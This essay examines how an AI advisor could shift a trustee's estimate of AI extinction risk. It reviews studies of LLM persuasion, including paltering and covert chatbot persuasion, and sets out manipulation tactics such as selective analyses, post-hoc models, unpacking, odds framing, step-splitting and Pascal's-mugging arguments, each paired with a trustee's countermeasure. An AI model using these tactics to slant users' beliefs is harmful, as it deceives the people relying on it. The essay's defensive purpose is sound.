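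The AI also remained somewhat persuasive while telling the truth. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, AI arguing for a conspiracy theory still raised belief by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second. When the AI was instructed to be accurate, the increase was 5.1 points.

The researchers describe this as paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are each true. The AI picked out suggestive facts, left out context, or put true statements side by side so that they implied something false. A fact-checker who checks each claim separately may find nothing to correct. The instruction clearly did not make the AI harmless, but it is uncertain how much paltering contributed, because the researchers identified it only after seeing the results and some of the claims in those conversations may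 still have been wrong.

### Persuasion when little is known

There is much less decisive evidence about a forecast for 2100 than about an old conspiracy theory. The closest comparison is Costello, Rabb and colleagues' *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026). They ran one experiment within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and another within days of the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. At the time, almost nothing was known about the first gunman's motives, and somewhat more was known about the second's.

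Conversations with an AI lowered belief in participants' own conspiracy theories by about 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment, compared with conversations about something else. A static list of the known facts lowered belief much less. *Just the Facts* found a drop of about 13 points for established theories, using the same comparison. The experiments used different people and models, but AI still seems able to persuade when evidence is scarce, though perhaps only half as much.

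The AI changed its approach when it had less information. It used less factual argument in conversations about the Trump attack than in those about old theories. It more often urged caution while little was known, asked open questions, and told people to rely on credible sources. In the Kirk conversations, where more was known, its approach was closer to the usual one.

Urging caution makes sense in the days after a shooting, when investigators will soon know more. It is harder to apply to a risk in 2100. An AI advisor could truthfully say that there is no proof AI will cause a catastrophe, whether the chance was 0.1% or 10%. It could equally say that nobody has proved AI safe, which sounds just as prudent but pushes the listener in the opposite direction.

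The experiments also tested only debunking. They do not show whether an AI could have promoted a conspiracy theory just as well while the facts were still missing, so they leave open whether any advantage truth has shrinks as evidence runs out. But if truth has an advantage because true claims come with better evidence, that advantage should be smallest where neither side has much evidence.

### Warnings and disclosure

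Warning people that an AI will try to change their minds does not seem to protect them much. In *Just the Facts*, participants who knew in advance lowered their belief by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 for those who did not know, a difference that could be due to chance. Labels do not seem to help much either. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

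*Just the Facts* shows that warning people that somebody wants to convince them does little to weaken good arguments. This is reassuring if the AI is right, since people who change their minds because of good evidence have no reason to change them back after such a warning. But a useful warning would also weaken false arguments, and the paper doesn't show that warnings do this, because it tested them only on an AI that was arguing against conspiracy theories.

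The warning also revealed only the AI's aim, not that a company would profit if participants changed their minds, which is what the trustee would most want to know. People might react more strongly to a financial interest, but they would still have to work out which way it biased the AI's argument.

More active protections look better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that teaching people a little about AI can help them resist its political persuasion. Correcting false claims afterwards also worked well in the conspiracy experiments. After the version of GPT-4o without safeguards had argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and a second AI rebutted its false claims. Belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation.

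People can also become more sceptical when they catch the AI in a mistake. In Schoenegger and colleagues' quiz, the AI started out about 13 percentage points more persuasive than human persuaders, but its lead shrank by about one point with each question. People became less likely to follow it when it argued for wrong answers, but not when it argued for right ones. The researchers revealed the correct answers only after the quiz, so people must have relied on what they already knew. Unless they got feedback, participants in Jones and colleagues' study kept trusting an AI that was always wrong. The questions in that study were harder, which may have given people fewer chances to notice the mistakes.

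The trustee could copy this by asking an AI advisor about subjects they know well before asking about 2100. This would probably expose an advisor that makes things up, but, like a track record, it would not reveal a bias limited to claims about 2100.

### From paid experiments to ordinary use

In most of these experiments, people were paid to discuss a set topic with an AI that was trying to persuade them, which is different from ordinary use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For some of them, the chatbot secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Others used a normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

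Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation. The researchers conclude that experiments like the ones above probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a long argument about politics.

Other evidence supports them. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models told to argue for one side persuaded people, while ordinary informational conversations had no detectable effect. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is still no sign of AI persuading people in the real world as it has in the laboratory, although any campaign or intelligence agency could use the technology.

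The trustee's situation is closer to the open conversation than to the covert one, because someone who asks an AI how likely extinction is, and what to do about it, has chosen the subject and wants to hear the arguments. A slant that would have little effect when spread over weeks of other requests could have much more in an hour's consultation just before a budget meeting. The AI would not have announced that it was trying to persuade, but *Just the Facts* suggests that announcing it makes little difference.

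How long the effect lasts also matters less for a single decision. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, and the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. That fading would help if the trustee could reconsider every year, but a foundation that has already signed a five-year grant will keep paying after the trustee's opinion has drifted back.

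AI can change what people do as well as what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour. In another experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7. The size of a change in opinion may be a poor guide to the change in behaviour, so an advisor might change the trustee's budget while hardly changing the trustee's estimate. The same researchers note that earlier work found that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated, and that conversations packed with information are less effective at getting people to act.

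### From settled facts to 2100

Very few measurements exist of how far persuasion moves people's estimates of a risk like extinction. At a Harvard event in 2026, where the persuaders were people, not AI systems, the audience's median estimate of existential risk from AI rose from 50% to 70%. The odds went from 1:1 to 7:3, a change that evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.3 would justify.

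The result shows that an audience can change its view of an unverifiable forecast substantially in a single sitting. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran for months but barely brought its two sides closer, probably in part because participants had to defend their numbers against informed opponents. An audience that starts at 50% is also far more worried than most forecasters. Polls before and after an event cannot separate the effect of the arguments from that of the speakers or the mood of the room. Above all, nobody can say whether the audience ended up closer to the truth.

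Most of the evidence about AI is even less directly relevant to the trustee's question, because it concerns politics or settled facts. Some of it probably still applies. People who cannot tell true claims from false ones in a conversation about tax policy are unlikely to do better in one about the year 2100. An AI's ability to quickly produce many relevant-sounding reasons should also help it persuade people on any subject.

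The benefit of instructing an advisor to be accurate is less likely to carry over in full to forecasts of extinction by 2100. Accurate facts about conspiracy theories mostly supported one conclusion, but those about extinction support a wide range of estimates. An accuracy instruction would therefore remove invented evidence but still let the advisor choose which facts to present.

The size of the effects may not carry over either. When GPT-4o without safeguards argued for a conspiracy theory, it moved the average participant from about 55 to 69 on the belief scale. If those figures were probabilities, the odds would have risen by a factor of about 1.8. The same factor would take a trustee from 1% to 1.8%, while adding the same 14 or so points would take them to nearly 15%. None of these experiments asked people for the probability of a very unlikely event, so they cannot show which estimate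 is closer. A trustee might leave the budget alone at 1.8% but would probably rewrite it at 15%.

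## How true statements about the future can mislead

An AI advisor that follows an instruction to be accurate still has to choose which analysis to run, how to explain the past, how much detail to give, how to express the probability, and whether to break the question into steps. Any of these choices can change the trustee's estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 without a false statement, and the choice of analysis can sway even a listener who reasons perfectly.

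### Choosing which evidence to produce

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge, who wants to decide correctly, initially believes there is a 30% chance of guilt and will convict if that probability reaches 50%. The prosecutor chooses which witnesses to call and which tests to order, but must report the full results.

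Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. If the investigation revealed the truth every time, she would convict 30% of the time. The prosecutor does best with a test that is less accurate than it could be. It always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, but it also points to guilt for three in every seven innocent defendants. This is what happens with 100 defendants:

| | Test points to guilt | Test points to innocence |
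|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

Half of the defendants in the first column are guilty, so that result raises the judge's estimate of the probability of guilt to exactly 50%, and she convicts. She convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the test to get convictions.

Bayes' rule does not prevent this. It requires only that the judge's credences after seeing the results average out to the 30% she started with, and they do (0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%). The prosecutor gains because the results that lower her credence lose him no convictions, since she would have acquitted those defendants anyway.

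Nobody has deceived the judge, but the investigation has not helped her. She decides correctly in 70 cases out of 100, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without looking at any evidence.

The same reasoning applies to an advisor that chooses which analysis to run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the trustee starts with a 2% credence in extinction and will move the grant budget if it reaches 5%. In problems of this kind, the persuader's best possible chance of success is the starting credence divided by the threshold. That is 0.3 / 0.5 = 60% for the prosecutor and 0.02 / 0.05 = 40% for the advisor. To reach 40%, the advisor would need an analysis that always gives an alarming result if the world is heading for extinction, and gives one about 39% of the time if it isn't.

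No real analysis of 2100 is that sensitive, so 40% is a ceiling. But an advisor could still achieve some of this effect by choosing which analysis to run. It might expect a survey of worried specialists to raise the trustee's estimate above 5%, and a study of how often past technologies caused disasters to leave it below 5%. It could then run only the survey and report it in full.

The trustee is also in a weaker position than the judge, who knows which test the prosecutor chose. Suppose an analysis gives an alarming result in 40% of worlds heading for extinction and in 20% of others. One such result has a likelihood ratio of 2, so it should raise the trustee's probability of extinction from 2% to 3.9%. But if the advisor ran five independent analyses and showed the trustee just one alarming result, the trustee has learned only that at least one of the five was alarming. That would happen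 92% of the time in worlds heading for extinction and 67% of the time in others. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.4, and the probability should rise only to 2.7%.

Two existing rules address hidden results. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that major medical journals consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone, and that American prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favours the accused. A trustee can likewise ask the advisor to name its analyses in advance or to list every analysis it ran.

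Disclosure does not solve the prosecutor's trick, because the prosecutor already discloses everything. The judge needs a better test. Somebody has to choose which analysis to run, and it is fair to choose the one from which the trustee would learn most, whatever the result. The trustee can check this by asking what other analyses the advisor could have run, and having it run the most informative of those too.

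### Explaining the past

An advisor can also offer a way to interpret the evidence without changing it. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) studies listeners who accept whichever explanation makes the known facts least surprising. In its main example, an investor is considering an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. The entrepreneur actually had the same chance of success each time. An investor who assumes this, and began with no idea what the chance was, should give the sixth company a 57% chance of success.

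A persuader who wants the investment says that something changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count and the probability of success is 80%. This explanation is false, but an investor who compares explanations only by how well they fit the record will choose it over the true one. The chance of seeing exactly this sequence of results is 8.3% under the persuader's explanation and 1.7% under the true one.

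The investor fails to account for the fact that the persuader chose the turning point after seeing the results. It could have come after any of the first four companies. If all four places were equally likely in advance, the average chance of the observed sequence is 3.8%, so the likelihood ratio for a change somewhere is 2.3, not 5. An investor who also believed beforehand that one entrepreneur in ten changes this way would raise the 57% only to about 61%. These corrections are not part of the original example, but they show how much of the persuader's success comes from choosing the story afterwards.

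Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that the better a story fits the facts, the less it can change a listener's mind, because expected facts give the listener no reason to change it. For example, one successful free throw can't prove that a basketball player is the next LeBron James, since ordinary players make free throws too.

Persuaders can mislead people more easily when the record is noisy, or when it is long and offers many possible turning points. It also helps them to give each listener a different explanation in private, which a chat system can easily do.

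Sometimes two explanations fit the past data equally well, so the data can't show which is right. Suppose AI systems could complete one-hour tasks in 2024, two-hour tasks in 2025 and four-hour tasks in 2026. One advisor says the length doubles every year, while another says each year's increase is an hour bigger than the last.

| Year | Doubling every year (hours) | Increase grows by an hour each year (hours) |
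|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1 | 1 |
| 2025 | 2 | 2 |
| 2026 | 4 | 4 |
| 2027 | 8 | 7 |
| 2030 | 64 | 22 |
| 2036 | 4,096 | 79 |

Both rules fit the three observations exactly, so either advisor could accurately show a curve passing through every point. But by 2036 their forecasts differ by a factor of about 50.

These numbers are invented, but critics have made a similar complaint about *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid AI progress. According to a critique quoted on the blog Marginal Revolution, a simple curve with three parameters fits the historical data just as well but gives drastically different forecasts of which tasks AI will be able to complete. Some of the scenario's authors have replied. The critique shows that fitting past data is not enough to choose between the two forecasts, but it does not show that the simple curve predicts better.

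Every forecast for 2100 needs some model of how the past continues, so offering one is not misleading in itself. An advisor has a good defence if it can explain why growth should follow the model and would have proposed the same model if it had led to a less convenient answer. The trustee should ask what other models fit about as well, what they predict, and how many the advisor tried. Hearing the true explanation is not enough, because the investor could know it and still prefer the false one.

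### Adding detail

A detailed story about the future can never be more probable than any one of its parts. If AI designs a virus that kills everyone, humanity goes extinct, but humanity could also go extinct in other ways. Adding the virus to a prediction of extinction can therefore only lower its probability, though it often makes the prediction more convincing.

In 1983, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman published the classic experiments on this mistake, which they called the conjunction fallacy. In one, they questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension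 alone and 0.47% for both events.

No forecaster contradicted themselves, because nobody rated both. The second group may also not have thought of an invasion of Poland until they read the question, which would have given them a good reason to raise their estimate of a suspension. In that case, the two groups' figures would differ because the first group's was too low.

This defence fails when the same person compares both possibilities. In October 1980, Tversky and Kahneman asked 93 people what would happen if the tennis player Björn Borg, who had just won his fifth Wimbledon title, reached the next final. Seventy-two percent thought he was more likely to lose the first set but win the match than to lose the first set. Another 56 people marked which sequences of sets would fit each description, and nearly all understood the wording correctly.

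People also made this error when money was at stake. Participants could win $25 if the sequence of colours they bet on appeared somewhere in 20 rolls of a die. One sequence was the same as another but with an extra colour at the start, so it could win only if the shorter one did. Of those who played for real money, 65% still chose the longer sequence, because its mix of colours looked more typical of the die.

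Asking the question differently helped much more. Tversky and Kahneman asked students to estimate how many men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and how many were over 55 and had had one. The table shows how often students gave a higher figure for the second group.

| How the researchers asked | Share who made the error |
|---|---|
| As percentages | 65% |
| As percentages, with an estimate of the share over 55 first | 31% |
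| As numbers out of 100 men | 25% |
| As numbers out of 100 men, with an estimate of the number over 55 first | 11% |

The trustee could use this method by asking the advisor to imagine 1,000 possible futures and estimate in how many humanity goes extinct by 2100, and in how many of those it happens the way the story describes. The first number must be at least as large as the second, and the gap shows how much the forecast depends on that story. Nobody has shown that the method works as well for extinction as for heart attacks, since there is no population of futures to count, but it makes the logical relationship between the two estimates easier to see.

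Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can also stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. A trustee who cannot think of any way for AI to cause extinction may need one. But a scenario's vividness, like that of the storyteller's ruined future, is not evidence that it will happen.

### Listing the possibilities

An advisor can also make an outcome seem more probable by describing the same outcome in more detail. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, call this unpacking, and propose that it works because people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. For example, people give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes", although these are the same event.

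One explanation is that people treat the list as a hint that the researchers consider these causes important. Tversky and Koehler tested this by asking people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. The digit clearly carried no hint, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

An advisor can use unpacking to push an estimate up or down, even when everything it lists is accurate. To get a high figure, it can ask about extinction from rogue AI, an AI-designed pathogen, a war between automated armies, or any other AI-related cause. To get a low figure, it can list ways humanity might survive, such as slower progress, effective regulation, or powerful AI turning out to be easy to control.

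The effect may be hard to correct with a formula. Support theory implies that people's probabilities for a claim and its opposite should add up to 100%. Idson, Krantz and colleagues found sums above and below 100% in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*. The theory therefore leaves out something about how people weigh evidence, so an advisor could not rely on it to calculate how much a particular list will distort someone's estimate.

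A list is useful when it reminds people of possibilities they would otherwise overlook. The advisor can keep it fair by listing the main routes to survival in as much detail as the main routes to extinction. The trustee can also check whether the separate estimates add up to a sensible total. If the three AI-related causes each seem to have a 1% chance, but the trustee had put all AI-related causes together at 1%, at least one of those figures has to change.

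### Percentages and "1 in X"

The largest change in answers in this section came from asking the same people about the chance of extinction in two formats. For the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates who were not in the tournament, first asking them for percentages. In a follow-up, it showed people from the same group ten reference probabilities and asked them to fill in X in a "1 in X" chance. The references included 1 in 2 for a coin landing on tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from a lightning strike, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming president of the United States.

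| Outcome by 2100 | Median answer as a percentage | Median answer as "1 in X", with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The estimates fell by factors of 750,000 and 600,000. For extinction caused by AI, the expected number of deaths fell from 160 million to about 270.

The survey asked for odds instead of percentages and also supplied examples, so it cannot show how much each change contributed to the result, though people often describe it as a comparison of the two formats. A later test suggests that the examples mattered. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Ezra Karger said that when the researchers removed the least likely examples, some people chose the lowest number that remained. Those people may have been bad at judging small probabilities, or may have meant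 only that the risk is very low.

Percentages have a similar problem. Someone who means "very unlikely" may pick a small whole number, such as 2%, without distinguishing it from 0.002%. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who described herself as an optimist about human extinction from AI and put the chance at about 15%. Neither format had a track record on questions like these, so the lower survey answers are not necessarily the true ones.

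An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute expected the "1 in X" format to have a smaller effect on experts, most of whom had already thought about these risks, and on superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. When Karger discussed the survey in 2024, nobody had yet tested the format on either group. A reader of the institute's announcement pointed out that the effect could be much smaller than in the public survey and still be enormous. If the format cut the experts' estimates by a factor of only 1,000, their 3% would become 0.003%.

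An AI advisor could exploit this with accurate examples. It could compare extinction with lightning strikes and presidential births to lower the trustee's estimate, or with a die landing on five (1 in 6) and the lifetime risk of dying in a car accident (about 1 in 100) to raise it. The same reader suggested that, even without examples, 0.1% sounds low to most people while 1 in 1,000, the same probability, sounds high.

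Examples can also make people more accurate. During the interview, Rodriguez guessed that fewer than one American in a million dies from a bee or wasp sting. Karger then told her that the figure for lightning is about 1 in 300,000, and she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, much closer to the correct figure of around 1 in 50,000. This is a single case, and Karger did not claim that such examples improve accuracy on average.

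An advisor can report its own estimate as both a percentage and a frequency, such as "2%, or 1 in 50", and compare it with familiar events, some more likely and some less. If it asks for the trustee's estimate, it should ask for both formats and point out any large difference between the answers. A trustee who answers 2% one day and 1 in a million the next has not yet formed an estimate that an argument could change.

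### Splitting a forecast into steps

Forecasters often divide a hard question into steps, estimate the probability of each step assuming that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply these probabilities. The product can be low even when each step is fairly likely. Six steps at 60% each give about 5%, and six at 80% give about 26%. Each of the six steps would have to be about 90% likely for the product to exceed 50%.

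The best-known AI example is Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which covers the period up to 2070. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Building highly capable AI systems that plan and understand their strategic situation becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
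| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Building systems that do not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building attractive ones that do | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do very serious damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Small changes to the probabilities of the steps make a large difference to the overall estimate. If the first five probabilities were each ten percentage points higher, the overall estimate would be 12%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, according to Longterm Wiki's *Carlsmith's Six-Premise Argument*.

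Critics think that estimating the probability of a catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities of its steps tends to give too low a number, a mistake they call the multiple-stage fallacy. People may not fully assume that the earlier steps have happened when they estimate the later ones. They may also be reluctant to give any step a probability close to 100%. And a catastrophe might happen by a route that skips one of the steps.

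The first problem can be severe. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of world. In one, controlling AI is very hard and each of six steps has a 95% chance. In the other, it is easy and each step has a 25% chance. Before anyone knows which world this is, each step looks 60% likely, and multiplying gives about 5%. The right answer is

0.5 × 0.95⁶ + 0.5 × 0.25⁶ = 0.37

or 37%. If the first step happens, this is probably the dangerous kind of world, so the probability of the second step should rise to 80%, and that of the sixth, if all the others have happened, to 95%. Someone who keeps writing 60% is multiplying the wrong numbers.

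Carlsmith's method avoids this error in principle, because his probabilities are conditional on the earlier steps. The dispute is about whether people can estimate probabilities that way. When a reader of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* raised the fallacy, Carlsmith agreed the concern was reasonable but did not think it was a reason to stop splitting claims into parts. Without the steps, people may not notice how many things have to be true. He had also included a version with fewer premises, though he acknowledged that it did not account for catastrophes that skip a step.

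The experiments on detail give some support to this reply. If people find a long chain of events more convincing than they should, estimating the probability of each link separately may correct their mistake.

The fallacy also explains only part of the disagreement about Carlsmith's figure. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares used three steps at 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He thought even this was probably too low, partly because of the fallacy. But six steps would have to average about 96% to give 77%, and most of Carlsmith's are far lower. Soares concluded that the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and his own 77% reflected a significant disagreement about AI, not just about method.

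Soares also argued that survival, rather than catastrophe, requires many things to go right. On that view, multiplying the probabilities of the steps raises the estimated chance of catastrophe instead of lowering it. If avoiding catastrophe takes six steps that are each 80% likely, the chance of avoiding it is 26% and the chance of catastrophe is 74%. An advisor can therefore push the estimate down by splitting catastrophe into steps, or up by splitting survival into steps.

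Splitting an outcome into steps is fair when the outcome requires every step, or when the advisor adds the probability of any routes that skip one. The trustee can test the result by asking for an overall estimate before seeing the steps, and then asking the advisor to split the opposite outcome in the same way. The chance of catastrophe and the chance of avoiding it have to add up to 100%. If the steps give a 5% chance of catastrophe and a 26% chance of avoiding it, the total is only 31%, so at least one of the calculations must be wrong.

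## When a listener may resist a convincing argument

A trustee who checks for all of these techniques may still find no flaw in an argument, such as an AI advisor's case for moving the whole grant budget. In his 2013 essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander argues that it is often sensible to refuse the conclusion of an argument you find convincing, even though doing so seems irrational.

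### Why a convincing argument may prove little

Alexander's example is ancient history. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, a writer of pseudohistory, and found him obviously correct. Then he found the rebuttals obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth only after reading other fringe authors. Each seemed to have practically proved a theory, but the theories contradicted each other. For example, Noah's Flood cannot be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. So some of the convincing arguments had to be wrong, and he could not tell which.

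His reasoning has four steps:

1. In some subjects, a skilled arguer can make a false claim sound as convincing to an outsider as a true one.
2. An outsider is then equally likely to feel convinced whether the claim is true or false.
3. By Bayes' rule, evidence that is equally likely either way should not change anyone's credence.
4. So the outsider should keep the credence they had before they heard the argument.

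The argument depends on its first step, which Alexander does not apply to every subject. He still trusts his own reasoning except in fields that he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments. But he thinks that somebody could talk the average uneducated person into almost anything, so such people are right to reject beliefs that sound weird.

The first step might hold for extinction by 2100. Informed people have argued for probabilities from well under 1% to more than 70%, so many of them must be badly wrong. In the conspiracy experiments, AI that wasn't instructed to be accurate was also about as persuasive for false claims as for true ones.

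Still, true and false claims are rarely exactly as easy to argue for, so it helps to put numbers on the difference. Suppose the trustee starts with a 2% credence in extinction. The first advisor could produce a compelling case 90% of the time if humanity is heading for extinction and 80% of the time if it is not. After hearing a compelling case from this advisor, the trustee's credence should be

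0.02 × 0.9 / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.8) = 0.018 / 0.802 = 2.2%

The second advisor could make a compelling case 90% of the time if the claim is true but only 10% of the time if it is false. Replacing 0.8 with 0.1 in the calculation gives a 15.5% probability that the claim is true. The same calculation shows what the trustee should think if an advisor tries to make a compelling case and fails.

| Chance of a compelling case if true / if false | Credence after a compelling case | Credence after a weak case |
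|---|---|---|
| 90% / 80% | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| 90% / 10% | 15.5% | 0.2% |

A compelling case from the first advisor barely raises the trustee's credence, because this advisor can nearly always make one. A weak case is more informative and halves the trustee's credence. The trustee would need 34 independent compelling cases from the first advisor to reach a credence above 50%, but only two from the second.

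These figures measure only how much the trustee learns from finding the case compelling. The facts in the case are separate evidence. If the advisor cites an experiment and the trustee confirms that it happened, the result has its own likelihood ratio. The trustee can therefore ignore how compelling the argument is and still update on the facts they have checked, allowing for what the advisor may have left out.

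### What an advisor gains by holding back

The two advisors may be equally able to argue persuasively for a false claim, but the second may decline to when the evidence is poor. The trustee needs to know how often an advisor would make a compelling case for something false, not whether it could. The trustee might hear identical arguments from both advisors and reasonably assign the claim a probability of 2.2% with one and 15.5% with the other.

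Restraint therefore makes an advisor more persuasive when it does argue, but only if listeners know about it. Suppose the trustee thinks the advisor is equally likely to be either kind. The chance of a compelling case for a false claim is then 45% and the likelihood ratio is 2, so the trustee should move only to 3.9%, and most of the benefit of restraint is lost.

An advisor with a reputation for restraint also has more to gain by deceiving people. Once they trust it to hold back, its false claims can shift their beliefs much more than those of an advisor known to argue for anything.

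### Pascal's mugging

Someone can concede that a claim is very unlikely and still argue for acting on it because the stakes are so large. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). In his example, a stranger asks for five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation for very large numbers, 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with about 7.6 trillion threes, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is vastly larger again.

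Nobody believes the stranger, but the very small probability they give the claim is not small enough to offset the stakes. On a common formal account of simplicity, each extra bit needed to describe a hypothesis halves its probability. A few symbols can describe a gigantic number, so the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote a more modest version, *Pascal's mugging* (2009), in which the mugger has forgotten his gun. He offers Pascal, who always maximises expected value, 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return for his wallet. Pascal thinks the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his promise is 1 in 10 quadrillion. The contents of the wallet are worth one happy day to him, so the expected gain is

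10¹⁸ / 10¹⁶ − 1 = 99 happy days

and Pascal hands it over.

Pascal had a better answer earlier in the conversation, when the mugger offered to repay him in money. He replied that the more the mugger promised, the less likely the mugger was to pay. Pascal then forgot this and gave a single probability for promises of any size, so the mugger only had to name a bigger number to win the argument.

An advisor could do the same to the trustee. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it says a grant has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction. With eight billion people alive, that saves 8,000 lives on average. The trustee objects that the chance is at most one in a billion, which would save at most eight. Without giving further evidence that the grant would work, the advisor then counts ten million billion people who might live in the future, which raises the average to ten million lives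 even at one in a billion.

Philosophers have proposed several replies, and each has a problem. The simplest is that the mugger's threat cancels out, because paying might be just as likely to kill the people as to save them. Yudkowsky accepts a similar reply to Pascal's original wager, since for every god who rewards believers there could be another who rewards atheists. But with finite stakes, the probabilities would have to cancel exactly, because even a slight difference multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3 outweighs everything else.

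The economist Robin Hanson suggested penalizing the probability that one person can decide the fate of a huge number of others, in proportion to that number, because very few people can ever be in that position. The penalty cancels out the size of the mugger's promise, so only the mugger's evidence counts. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky points out that if the number is large enough, no evidence can convince the listener, even if the mugger tears a hole in the sky. The problem is less serious within the observable universe. By his rough estimate, the penalty on believing that humans will decide its future is a factor of 10⁶⁸. About 226 bits of evidence would overcome that, and human eyes take in far more every second.

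Other replies change how people value gambles. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show why these have drawbacks too. They imagine a dying woman with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that has a 99.9% chance of working. He then offers 100 years with a slightly lower probability, and keeps making similar offers. Each trade looks excellent. After 50,000 of them, her ticket is for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and she dies that night.

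A theory of value allows only three responses to the devil. On a reckless theory, the final ticket is worth taking. On a timid theory, one of the trades is not worth making, which means that no prize, however large, would make up for a tiny drop in probability. The third option is that each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first. This gives up transitivity, the rule that if each option in a chain is better than the one before, the last is better than the first.

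Capping how good an outcome can be would protect Pascal, but it makes a theory timid. Beckstead and Thomas find such caps especially hard to believe for suffering, because an extra year of misery does not seem to become less bad as the years add up. Treating very small probabilities as zero is also timid, since a tiny drop in a prize's probability can put it below the cutoff. The trustee would also have to decide which probability the cutoff applies to. The chance of extinction might be 2%, while the chance that one grant prevents it is far smaller.

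Refusing to believe in magic does not solve the problem either. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a mugger in a pub tries to get Pascal to buy him a pint by appealing to plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action affects the fate of humanity.

Not every warning about extinction is a Pascal's mugging. Yudkowsky regrets that people now use the term for any appeal with high stakes, because high stakes do not imply a low probability. People take the lifetime risk of dying in a car accident seriously, and a 2% risk is twice as large.

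A listener can test how much a recommendation depends on evidence by asking the advisor whether it would still recommend the grant if the probability were a thousand times lower. If it would, the evidence has little effect on the recommendation. This test goes beyond what these papers propose. Yudkowsky wondered whether his own reluctance to pay came from an instinct to resist arguments "anyone could make". Alexander's reason for resisting is similar, since a speaker can name a larger number just as easily whether the claim is true or false.

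### What resistance costs

People who do not want to change their minds can easily use Alexander's rule as an excuse. A trustee who likes the present budget can dismiss every argument for changing it as merely clever, while accepting equally clever arguments for keeping it. A trustee who resists in good faith would also resist an argument of the same quality for keeping the budget.

The rule also protects whatever people happened to believe first. Alexander notes that people in some circles find it weird to claim that astrology doesn't work. On ancient history he could rely on what professors of archaeology think, but the trustee has no such consensus to rely on because specialists and superforecasters disagree. The trustee's own 2% estimate may not be worth defending either, since people's estimates of extinction risk can depend heavily on how the question is asked.

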